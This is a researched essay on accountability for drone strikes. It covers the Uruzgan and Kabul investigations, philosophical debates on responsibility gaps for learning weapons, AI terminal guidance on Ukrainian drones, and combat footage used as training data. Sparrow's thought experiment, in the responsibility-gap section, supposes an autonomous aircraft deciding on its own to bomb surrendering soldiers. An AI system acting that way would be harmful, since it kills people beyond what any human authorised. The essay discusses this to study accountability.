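Major General Timothy McHale's investigation filled about 2,000 pages and included 57 interviews. By comparing the transcript with the typed messages, his team could see exactly where a warning about children had weakened on its way to the captain. They also used the video to challenge witnesses. Colonel Gus Benton, a senior special forces commander who had pressed for a strike from another base, told them the vehicles were closing in on Khod. One of McHale's officers pointed to the direction indicator in the corner of the video, which showed the vehicles heading south-west, and Benton admitted he had missed it.

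The interviews revealed doubts that the captain never heard about. A military lawyer at the Kandahar headquarters had told the commander there that he saw no hostile act or intent, although under questioning he confused matters by saying that the vehicles met the definition of an imminent threat. Officers at Kandahar then agreed to have other helicopters stop the vehicles and search them. The captain in Khod did not know about this plan. He had heard that women and children were leaving nearby villages, took this as a sign of an approaching attack, and ordered the strike.

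The record included every word the Predator crew spoke in Nevada, but it could not settle what the captain had told his own headquarters in Kandahar. The captain insisted that he told Kandahar between 8.20 and 8.30 that he was about to attack. The officer on duty there insisted that headquarters would have stopped him if he had. The copies of the captain's reports that investigators received ended at 6.50, and nobody explained what had happened to the rest.

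McHale called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that two command posts had failed to analyse what they received. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior officers. These were administrative letters, not criminal penalties, though the Los Angeles Times noted that a reprimand usually ends an officer's career. McChrystal also asked the Air Force to investigate the Predator crew, and the United States made condolence payments to the families.

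The chief screener, who had also shaped the decision, was a civilian contractor. McHale was surprised to learn this when he interviewed her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011).

McHale found no breach of the law of war or of the rules of engagement. Holder, whose study the British campaign group Article 36 published, thinks this is the most troubling part of the case. In his reading, the crew and the controller treated the rules as a checklist to complete before they could attack, and so never asked who the passengers were. The investigators blamed the pilot for passing on the screeners' reports inaccurately. They did not object when the controller presented a child as a combatant, and they described the controller as "the most mature voice on the radio".

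Holder acknowledges that one case cannot show how common this is. He also somewhat overstates how much the investigators accepted. Gregory's reading of the file shows that McHale wanted the military to stop using the term "military-aged male", because it had come to imply that any adult man was hostile. But Holder is right that a detailed record can support a finding that nobody broke the rules, if the people recorded knew the rules and chose their words to fit them.

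### Ten deaths in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American evacuation from Afghanistan, a US drone struck a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The operators believed the car held Islamic State fighters and explosives, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three of his children died with him, and CIVIC (2021), a group that campaigns for the protection of civilians in war, lists other victims aged two and three. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake in mid-September, a week after *The New York Times* published its reconstruction of Ahmadi's day.

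Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike team's communications and the intelligence it had used. He found execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that the team failed to notice a child just before the strike. Said called the strike an honest mistake and found no violation of the law of war.

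The Pentagon watchdog who investigated the mistaken Kabul drone strike did not recommend discipline, according to Euronews' *Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021). Two senior generals reviewed his findings before the final decision. Neither called for anyone to be punished, and nobody was, according to SBS's *No US troops to be punished over Kabul drone strike*. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, attributed the deaths to a breakdown in process and ruled out negligence, misconduct and poor leadership.

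Outsiders can hardly check that judgement because the Pentagon released a fact sheet but classified the report, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). The Uruzgan transcript is public because the Los Angeles Times obtained it through a freedom of information request and Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published it in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. In late 2021 Holder described the Uruzgan papers as still the only public record of a military drone crew during a live operation.

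Both cases had a human operator and an extensive record, and both led to an explanation, but only one led to career-damaging letters. Part of the reason is that so many people took part. Said told reporters that he had found an "aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved", with no individual's conduct bad enough to be criminal. The crews could still explain their actions. McHale's team could ask the Predator pilot why he held to the flanking theory, and he had an answer, convincing or not.

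### Why a learning machine might leave nobody to blame

After Uruzgan and Kabul, investigators knew who had made the mistakes, and senior officers decided how severely to treat them. Philosophers had already described a harder case, in which a machine does wrong and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this problem its name.

He argues that people are responsible for what happens only if they have control over it, which means they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between different courses of action. As long as an ordinary machine behaves as its manual describes, the operator knows what it will do and is responsible for the consequences. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible.

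Machine learning upsets this arrangement. Nobody can work out how a neural network will behave from its internal numbers, so its makers can only test it on examples. A machine that keeps learning in use also changes after its makers release it. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that remembers which kinds of terrain were easy to cross, then drives into a hole because of what it has learned. The operator did not command it to do so, and the programmer can fairly reply that the method was sound and that experience on Mars misled the rover.

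Matthias thinks that society will not give up such machines, so it will have to live with the gap or find new rules. His examples of learning machines include one that flies, for which he cites a University of Florida project from 2000, *Learning to Fly: Modeling Human Control Strategies in an Aerial Vehicle*. Work on copying a human pilot was therefore cited from the start of this debate, though Matthias does not discuss what that pilot might be responsible for.

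Only part of his argument applies to a policy that engineers train on recorded flights and then leave unchanged. They cannot interpret its parameters either, but they can test the exact version that the army will use. It behaves unexpectedly because of distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in the training data, and not because it kept learning after delivery. Engineers can foresee that this will happen, but usually not what the policy will do.

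Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) uses the problem to argue against a whole class of weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It understood the situation and had a reason to bomb them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A person who did this would be tried for a war crime.

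The argument depends on the moral premise that somebody must be able to bear responsibility for each death in war. Sparrow thinks we owe this even to enemies, because killing people without anyone having to answer for it treats them like vermin. He also thinks their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then considers who might answer for the bombing.

The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

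Armed forces prefer to place responsibility on the commander who ordered the machine into battle. Sparrow replies that the order influences what such a machine does but does not determine it. The more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish an officer for the choice.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that other people would recognise as real. Destroying a robot would therefore count as punishment only if the robot could suffer in that way. But then it would have moral claims of its own, and sending it to die in place of soldiers would bring no moral gain. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the premise that machines are not fit subjects for punishment, but nobody proposes to put a present-day drone on trial.

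Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commander doesn't control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

Sparrow's argument applies only to a machine that chooses in some stronger sense than being hard to predict, and he admits that this sense remains "somewhat mysterious". His example is an aircraft with something like beliefs and desires, which is far more than either the American directive or the ICRC requires of an autonomous weapon. He accepts that a weapon that is merely hard to predict resembles long-range artillery, and that the officer who uses it remains responsible. On that view, an officer who uses the Harpy, which attacks any radar it detects, is responsible for its attacks.

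*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues against him that autonomous weapons are not morally objectionable in principle. On this view, it is incoherent to say that a machine makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them, and if it makes none, the people behind it are responsible. The example of the child soldier answers the general point well, since children make decisions without being fully responsible for them. It works less well for a network that turns camera images into steering commands, because nobody has shown that such a network resembles a child in the relevant way.

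### Can the commander answer for it?

The most practical reply to Sparrow is that commanders take risks with every weapon. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible for the people they hit. To be responsible, the officer needs to know only what kind of harm may result and roughly how likely it is, not which person will die. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), extends this reply to argue against the premise that the commander lacks control. The commander decides whether to launch the weapon, and so controls whether it does harm, even without choosing each target.

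This reply works well if somebody has measured the risk. Armies have fired enough shells to know how widely they scatter. But a learned policy's error rate holds only in conditions like those of the test, so an officer who sends the weapon somewhere unfamiliar takes a risk of unknown size. If the officer knows this, sending the weapon anyway may be reckless, and there is no gap in responsibility. If the army told the officer that the weapon was reliable, much of the responsibility moves to whoever gave that assurance.

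The remaining case is the officer who took every reasonable precaution but whose weapon killed the wrong people anyway. Some philosophers suggest that a person of high rank could accept responsibility beforehand for whatever the machine does. This answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the person accepts it voluntarily. The victims' families would then know who was responsible, but that person may have no idea why the machine attacked that car and not another, and so could not explain it to them. The promise would also need to carry a definite penalty. After the Kabul strike, senior officials decided that nobody should face consequences.

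Responsibility can also be shared. The engineers, the testers, the officials who bought the weapon and the officer who launched it each made choices, and each can be responsible for a part even if no one is responsible for the whole. This account fits large organisations better than one that looks for a single culprit. Unfortunately, it also fits Said's finding about Kabul, where each person's share was so small that no one was disciplined. An army that relied on shared responsibility would have to decide in advance who answers for which part.

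Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argues that those who believe in the gap haven't made clear when it occurs or why it would be so bad. The original papers partly support him. Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault and that society spreads their cost through taxes and insurance. Sparrow accepts that in war it is sometimes impossible to hold anyone responsible, and objects only to weapons that make this typical.

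If a machine killed far fewer civilians than human crews did, it would seem odd to prefer the crews because we can blame them, especially if we then don't. Sparrow's best answer is that the threat of prosecution deters war crimes. If courts can't identify anyone responsible, that threat disappears and armies will fight with less restraint. The comparison also depends on an honest count of the machine's victims, which the first American statements about Kabul give little reason to take for granted. Who is criminally liable and when a state must pay compensation are separate legal questions.

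### What control would have to mean

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took a different approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Diplomats were already using the phrase "meaningful human control" in talks about autonomous weapons, but had not agreed on what it meant. The philosophers proposed two conditions for it, both adapted from the theory of responsibility that Matthias had drawn on.

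The tracking condition requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the moral reasons of those who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the people in charge want to spare civilians, the system should change what it does when a child appears. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designed or uses the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly blame them for its effects.

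Having a person press the button is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet these conditions. The Uruzgan operation did reasonably well on tracing, because it involved many people who understood their equipment and knew they might have to answer for its use. It failed badly on tracking, because the screeners' reports of children and their doubts about flanking, which should have changed the decision, were softened or lost on the way to the captain.

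Tracking is also a demanding test for a machine trained by imitation. If snow and friendly troops always appeared together in the recordings, a cloned policy could learn to avoid a tree line because of the snow, while the pilot avoided it because of the troops, and still match the pilot on every recorded flight. It would fail the tracking condition the first time friendly troops stood among trees without snow. High agreement with recorded operators therefore isn't evidence of control in this sense. Engineers would need to change only the relevant fact and see whether the policy's behaviour changes.

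The tracking condition is weak because someone has to say which reasons count. The Predator crew's system responded too strongly to one human reason, the wish to protect the soldiers in Khod. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tell us to look for a connection between human reasons and machine behaviour, but that connection can be perfect even when the reasons are bad.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

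Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, worried that blame would fall on the wrong person rather than on no one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes accidents in which the public and investigators blamed the nearest human operator for the behaviour of a system they barely controlled. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

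One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced up, and pilots who were used to automated flight suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand with confusing instruments. They made serious mistakes, but the airline industry had designed a job in which they rarely practised manual flying.

A drone operator who approves targets suggested by software could easily end up in this position. Sparrow described this problem in 2007, using the example of fighter pilots who rely on a computer to mark objects on their screens as friend or foe. Even if the computer marks an object wrongly, the pilot is the one who fires the missile. An operator with two seconds to accept or reject a box marked "tank" is the last person to act and therefore the easiest to blame.

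The transcript shows that the Predator crew over Uruzgan received correct information and chose to play it down, so they were not a crumple zone, although McHale criticised them more harshly than almost anyone else. It also shows that they were not solely to blame, because the controller had called the vehicles bad before the crew saw them. A detailed record can protect an operator from unfair blame as well as expose a guilty one. To do this for an operator using learned recognition software, the record would have to include what the software displayed, its confidence level and how long the operator had to respond.

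### Does a copied operator share the blame?

Neither Matthias nor Sparrow considers the operator whose actions a machine is trained to imitate. Suppose engineers train a drone on an operator's recorded attacks, and it later kills a farmer. The operator was at home and had never heard of the project. In some sense the drone acted as the operator taught it to, and it might have spared the farmer if the operator had flown differently. Is the killing in any sense the operator's act?

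The operator is one of the causes of the attack on the farmer, but so are the people who built the camera. The operator is not responsible under Matthias's conditions, because the operator did not know about the farmer, did not decide to attack him and had no chance to do anything else. Ignorance of the later use strengthens this conclusion, because a person can't take precautions against a use that nobody has mentioned.

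The operator's lack of consent matters less to responsibility than what the operator foresaw and controlled. An operator might sign a form that allows the army to use all recordings for any purpose. This would make the use of the recordings fairer to the operator, but the operator still would not control what engineers do with them or know where the drone will fly. Refusing consent would not excuse an operator who knew that the army was training a weapon and deliberately recorded unlawful attacks for it to copy.

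Whether a pilot shares responsibility can therefore depend on how engineers collect the data. A pilot who corrects a weapon's policy round by round, as in DAgger, knows what the corrections are for and can see some of the machine's mistakes. That pilot is more like an instructor than like someone whose archived flights were used as training data, and could be partly responsible for teaching the machine carelessly. But an instructor who supplies steering commands has not decided whom the drone should attack.

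An operator is also less the author of a machine's actions than the word "copying" suggests. A policy trained on thousands of flights blends the habits of many pilots and may produce a command that none of them gave. Suppose some pilots steer left around a tree and others steer right, and the policy averages their turns and flies the drone into it. It makes little sense to attribute the crash to any of those pilots, since each showed the machine a safe way past.

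Sometimes, though, the machine copies an operator's mistake. During the stop for prayers near Khod, the Predator crew and the screeners both identified weapons that did not exist. If engineers had used those identifications as training labels, they would have taught a recogniser to find rifles where anxious people expected them. The crew would be responsible for their errors that morning, but whoever turned those errors into labels without checking what lay in the wreckage would have made a separate error, with more time to think and no soldiers waiting for an answer.

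For this reason, the people who choose the recordings are better candidates for responsibility than the people who appear in them. Those who choose know they are building a weapon, and they can inspect the examples and remove the bad ones. Sparrow's programmer loses control of a machine that learns from its own experience, but someone who assembles a fixed set of recordings has a good deal of control over what the machine learns from. They can check, for instance, whether an archive includes enough approaches that a pilot called off.

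The second strike on the wounded soldier near Kupiansk would be a hard case for such a person. The pilot is responsible for that attack, lawful or not. If engineers add the video to the training data for target selection as an example of a correct decision, and a later drone kills a man lying injured and no longer fighting, the pilot did not attack that second man. Somebody watched the first video, or should have, and decided that it showed what a drone should do.

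## Jamming in Ukraine moves the final approach onto the drone, 2022 to early 2025

In Ukraine, drones first took over the last few hundred metres of the flight from the pilot, a more modest step than the machines making their own choices that worried Matthias and Sparrow. Engineers moved this task onto the drone because the radio link to the pilot kept failing there. The move also changed how long a person could still call off an attack.

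### A weak radio link

In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) counted the flights of the Ukrainian FPV team he volunteered with for six months. The drone hit its target and exploded in 43% of flights. Enemy jamming brought down 31%. Another 3% failed because of Ukrainian jamming that the team had not been warned about, and at least 3% more because of interference from other drones. In about one flight in ten, the drone reached its target but the charge did not detonate. These figures exclude missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. Including them lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30%.

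A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so that the drone can no longer pick out its pilot's commands. According to CSIS, Russian forces use large installations to disrupt wide areas and portable jammers to protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position. A drone may therefore fly several kilometres without trouble and lose contact with its pilot just before it arrives. Ukrainian infantry also carried small jammers, and Jajcay writes that they switched them on whenever they heard a drone, without waiting to find out whose it was.

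The link also fails without jamming. The pilot may be 10 kilometres away, and as the drone descends, hills and buildings come between them. To work around this, pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and let momentum carry it the rest of the way. Nobody could call off such an attack in its last moments either, but it often missed, especially if the target was as small as a doorway.

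Good pilots were also scarce. The standard Ukrainian course took about five weeks, and Jajcay doubted the quality of its graduates. Most of the pilots he met had skipped it and learned on the job. Even experienced pilots regularly flew into trees and power lines. Moving targets made the work harder, because the signal could lag by two or three seconds, according to CSIS, and a vehicle driving towards the drone left the pilot very little time to correct.

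### Other ways past the jammers

One remedy was the fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a thin cable behind it to carry video and commands. Because the drone doesn't rely on radio, jammers cannot disrupt the link. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of these drones to August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region.

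The cable had drawbacks. A drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range, at a time when an ordinary FPV flight used up about $500 of equipment. The cable could snag, and the pilot could not circle a target or double back without risking a tangle. Jajcay never flew a cable-controlled drone himself, but several operators told him they resisted using them. Crews who spoke to CEPA, a Washington think tank, complained of short range and long preparation times, and one said that vehicles sometimes got stuck when discarded cable wrapped round their wheels.

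Fibre helps considerably with accountability because the pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact, and the recording on the ground covers the whole approach. The pilot can still turn the drone away in the last seconds.

Other remedies still relied on a radio link. A second drone hovering partway along the route could relay the signal. Some newer links hopped between frequencies, though these were still rare on FPV drones when Jajcay served. VGI-9, a targeting system that manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used, has a mode that the pilot switches on when jamming begins. The drone then holds its height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. This mode does not help it hit a vehicle that carries its own jammer.

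Jajcay's preferred alternative was the mortar. A shell cost less than $100, and a trained crew could land one in under five minutes, while his drone team needed about 15 minutes from request to strike. He could not remember hitting any target beyond mortar range. Most of his team's flights were against targets that another weapon had already hit. His experience covers one team in one sector, but it suggests that commanders sometimes faced jamming only because they had chosen a drone for a job that didn't need one.

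### Marking a target and letting go

Terminal guidance lets the drone steer itself on the final approach. The pilot flies to the area by hand, looks for a target and marks it on the screen. Software then finds the marked object in each new picture, calculates how far off target the drone is heading, and corrects the course. The software runs on board, so it keeps working after the link is lost. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the marking to the focus tracking that good cameras have had for years, and does not consider it much of a revolution.

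NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight outside Kyiv of a drone from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose guidance modules dozens of military units use. An employee drove a car along a dirt road, and a pilot selected the car on his screen. When the screen flashed red, he let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The company's system takes over for the last 500 metres. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* puts this distance at 100 to 1,000 metres for Ukrainian systems in general.

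The difficult part is continuing to track the right object. A simple tracker follows a patch of the image. If a truck drives into the shade of some trees, the patch changes, and the tracker may switch to a piece of the background that now matches better. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that his main improvement was software that recognises the target itself as it passes through shadow or behind branches.

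The software takes over steering only for the final approach. The pilot finds and identifies the target, and the software then just has to keep recognising it. Some products do more of the recognition. A kit from the Ukrainian company ZIR picks out infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars by itself, and CSIS reports that it can lock on from a kilometre away. The pilot still chooses what to attack. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls this "task-level autonomy". Reports of drones that pick their own targets concern other systems.

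Little of this resembles the laboratory systems that learn to fly by imitating human pilots. NPR reports that The Fourth Law's neural network was trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles. In the version the company showed CSIS, a separate algorithm flies the drone. Neither account mentions training on a pilot's stick movements.

### How much did it help?

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that one or two drones could then do the work of eight or nine. The second figure adds little to the first, because if each drone succeeds with probability p, a crew needs 1/p drones per success on average, which is about eight at 12% and 1.3 at 75%. CSIS also reports a three- to fourfold gain, which fits a starting rate of 20%, but from 10% the gain would be at least sevenfold.

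These numbers come from interviews with people from several military organisations and companies. They agreed on the numbers, but the companies have products to sell. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. The numbers also depend on how success is defined. Operators expect a guided drone to strike within what they call a reasonable radius, so it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily the weak spot that would destroy it.

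By Jajcay's count, jamming and interference ended about 37 of every 100 flights. The 43 successes all came from the other 63, a rate of about 68%. If guidance had saved all 37 and those drones had done as well as the rest, the team's success rate would have risen from 43% to about 68%.

That is close to the bottom of CSIS's range, so a rate of 70% is believable. But the gain would be about 1.6 times, rather than three or four, because his team started from a much higher rate than the crews CSIS describes. Guidance might also have saved some flights that pilots lost through their own mistakes, but it could not have saved a drone that was jammed before its pilot had seen a target to mark.

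The Fourth Law claims an increase from 20% to 80%, which Azhnyuk bases on preliminary results from one brigade that uses his products. CSIS also interviewed him, so the two sets of figures may not be independent. Neither set comes from a comparison in which the same crews flew guided and unguided drones against similar targets under similar jamming. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the software rather than from better cameras, easier targets or more careful crews.

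Three months after the CSIS study, ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) gave a much less favourable account. It found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale by early June 2025. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw". He said it usually worked on fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to get a quadcopter close enough to its target to use it. The drones also had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise anything at 500 metres.

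Another manufacturer described a related problem in the summer of 2024. The Russians had put jammers along the front line as well as beside their vehicles, so drones had trouble staying connected from takeoff. These complaints and the high success rates CSIS reported could both be accurate if the rates mainly describe drones that got far enough to lock on.

Russia had already had trouble with its Lancet-3, an attack drone that gained machine vision in the second half of 2023. Videos from its operators' screens began to show a box around the target and the words "target locked". In footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Soon afterwards the journalist David Hambling noticed that the box had disappeared from new videos, and concluded that Russia had withdrawn the software. A Breaking Defense article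 that February pointed out that nobody could confirm this. It was also impossible to tell from video alone whether the software had been flying the drone or just highlighting the target for the operator.

If the debris had been an occupied house, an investigator would need to know how often such failures happened. One published video does not show that, and the army that has the other recordings has little reason to release them.

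Of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, Breaking Defense reports that only 10,000 definitely used AI guidance, though Bondar cautioned that the real number might be much higher. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that AI guidance was used on a large scale in FPV drones from 2025 and in longer-range fixed-wing drones from 2026. He thinks that Jajcay was right to be disillusioned at the time, but that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. ISW's verdict on the first half of 2025 is therefore out of date.

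### Deciding earlier and from further away

Soldiers can now learn to use a drone with these features in between half an hour and a day, according to CSIS. The shortest times seem to cover only the guidance, since somebody still has to fly the drone to the area. The software replaces skill at steering, but a person must still judge whether the figure beside a truck is a soldier, and half an hour's training gives little practice at that.

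Guidance could also improve an operator's judgement. A pilot who is constantly correcting the course has little attention left for anything else. If guidance takes over the steering, the pilot can study the video, but only while the feed lasts.

To get past a portable jammer, the operator has to mark the target while the drone is still outside the jammer's range, at least 200 to 300 metres away. With any camera, marking the target from further away gives better protection against jamming but a poorer view of the target. If the camera has a 90-degree field of view and a picture 640 columns wide, each column covers about 1.6 metres at a distance of 500 metres. A car is then about three columns long and a person is narrower than one. At 100 metres, the car takes up 16 columns. A camera with a narrower field of view shows more detail at the same distance.

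The operator can still intervene while the link works. VGI-9 lets the pilot nudge the drone's path after lock-on. WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, attended a field test in which a drone from The Fourth Law dived at an old Lada by itself. The operator took back control just before impact to save the car for the next round. An operator in battle could spare a civilian in the same way, but only if the link still worked, and guidance is most useful when the link has failed.

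### A cyclist appears after lock-on

In an imaginary attack, a drone operator targets a military truck parked on a village road. The truck carries a jammer with a range of 250 metres. The operator sees nobody nearby and marks the truck when the drone is 500 metres away. At 20 metres per second, the drone will hit the truck after 25 seconds, but the jammer will cut its link to the operator after 12.5 seconds. Then a cyclist comes out from behind a house and rides towards the truck.

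If the cyclist appears when the drone is 400 metres away, the operator has 7.5 seconds before the link fails. The signal delay that CSIS mentions takes up two or three of those seconds, which leaves about five to notice the cyclist, understand what is about to happen and turn the drone away. An operator who is watching closely could do that. If the cyclist appears when the drone is 200 metres away, the link has already failed, so the operator cannot see the cyclist. The drone flies on for another ten seconds and hits the truck.

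| How the drone flies | Cyclist appears at 400 metres | Cyclist appears at 200 metres |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, over radio | The pilot can turn away | The pilot has lost control, and the drone will probably miss |
| By radio, with terminal guidance | The operator can take over and turn away | The drone hits the truck |
| By hand, over fibre-optic cable | The pilot can turn away | The pilot can turn away |

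The cyclist might survive an attack by a hand-flown radio drone only because the drone fails. Terminal guidance removes that accidental protection. If the drone is controlled by cable instead, the pilot has a real chance to stop the attack.

The law of war requires an attacker to cancel an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not a military one, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. After the link fails, this operator can learn nothing more about the target or the people near it, so marking the truck is the last decision a person makes. An investigator would have to judge the operator on that decision, asking whether the operator knew about the jammer, whether people were likely to appear on that road within half a minute, and whether the crew could have waited or used a drone with a cable.

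An artillery crew cannot call back a shell either, but a shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it, whereas a guided drone follows its target. If the truck is driving away at 40 kilometres an hour, the drone gains on it by only about nine metres each second and needs almost a minute to close the 500 metres. By then the truck has travelled more than 600 metres and may have reached a market square that the operator never saw.

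Engineers could program the drone to break off whenever the link fails, but then a jammer would protect the truck as well as it did before. They could also program it to turn away from any vehicle with a person beside it. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software can tell a tank from a human but cannot yet tell a soldier from a civilian, so this rule would spare the cyclist but also every truck with a soldier standing next to it. An army might accept the rule near a village but not at the front.

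The video that reaches the ground ends when the link fails, 12.5 seconds before impact. If the cyclist appears after that and no second drone is watching, the operator never sees the cyclist, and the recording shows only the operator marking a military truck on an empty road.

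## Combat recordings become training data, 2024 to 2026

A large archive of drone videos is very useful for building software that recognises tanks, even if each video stops 12 seconds before impact and is poor evidence on its own. Hunder (2024), in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, reported that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had stored two million hours (about 228 years) of drone video since 2022.

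OCHI is a non-profit system that takes in live video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its makers built it so that commanders could see all the feeds from their part of the front side by side on one screen. They later realised that the video would make a useful record of the war and started to keep it. By the end of 2024 the archive was growing by five or six terabytes a day. OCHI's founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters that software could learn from it to spot targets, judge how well weapons work, and find the angles and flight paths at which they work best. Video can show all of those things, but usually not whether the crew should have attacked at all.

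### Letting companies into the archive

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has its own archive, most of which comes from DELTA, the system Ukrainian units use to share battlefield information, including live drone video. The ministry's recognition software, Avengers, searches that video for Russian equipment, and by late 2024 the ministry was reporting 12,000 detections a week.

In January 2026 Brave1, a state-backed programme for defence start-ups, opened its Dataroom, where companies train and test models on selected daylight and thermal images. According to CEPA, the Dataroom is meant to speed up work on systems that detect and intercept threats from the air. *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* (Macaulay, 2026) reports that the American software company Palantir helped to develop it. By mid-June, 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to Hubina's *Over half a million hours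 of drone footage*.

On 12 March the government made a broader offer that included foreign partners. The Ministry of Defence promised them millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights in *Ukraine is the first country in the world*. The prime minister called the scheme an experimental project, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). By August the platform was called Avengers Labs and held five million annotated frames. The ministry announced in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the first Ukrainian companies had signed licences. Britain signed up the same month. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, dates a similar German partnership to April, and Singsit's *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access* (2026) reports a Danish letter of intent in November.

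Five million frames amount to about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. If the ministry drew them from 50,000 flights, it kept an average of 100 frames from each, whereas a four-minute FPV flight contains 7,200. This is a sensible way to teach recognition, because a hundred varied pictures of a tank are more useful than thousands of nearly identical ones. But nobody could reconstruct a pilot's decisions from the frames it kept.

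### The model leaves and the footage stays

A company that wants to use Avengers Labs first applies to the ministry, which checks that the company is not under sanctions, does no business in Russia or occupied territory, and has no owners or managers with ties to Russia. The company then writes the code to train and test its model. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers submit this code to a secure platform, where the training takes place. They can train on the data but cannot copy or extract it.

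The company can train a model without its own copy of the frames because the model doesn't need to keep them. The platform runs a frame through the model, compares the output with the label, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network, repeating this many times. After training, the company has a file of numbers that it can install in a drone, while the frames remain on the ministry's computers.

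The ministry also anonymizes the data and delays its release to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting, according to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). The ministry keeps the platform separate from DELTA's other databases. Defense News reports that the platform follows American security standards and that large consulting firms audit it every year. Audits of this kind check who can access the data, but not whether objects in the footage are labelled correctly.

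Ukraine has a reason besides secrecy to keep the footage. In *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that Ukraine would lose its bargaining power if it handed the videos over once and for all. Partners who must return for fresh data have a reason to stay on good terms, and the ministry can change or withdraw their access.

The arrangement complicates any later investigation. Suppose a British company trains a model in Avengers Labs, and a drone using it mistakes a tractor for a tank. The company can give investigators its code and its model, but the investigators would have to ask Kyiv for the training frames. The ministry keeps adding frames, so it would also need a record of which ones the model was trained on. And if anonymizing the frames removed the time and place, nobody may be able to trace a doubtful frame to the strike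 it came from.

Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, keeps its Ukrainian footage outside Ukraine. In June 2026 it added more than half a million hours of drone video from the war to its library, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). It had already labelled the aircraft, vehicles and ground activity in the footage. Approved users in Ukraine, the United States and other NATO countries can train AI models on it. Enabled Intelligence's chief executive, Peter Kant, did not disclose where the footage came from or which defence customers the company works with.

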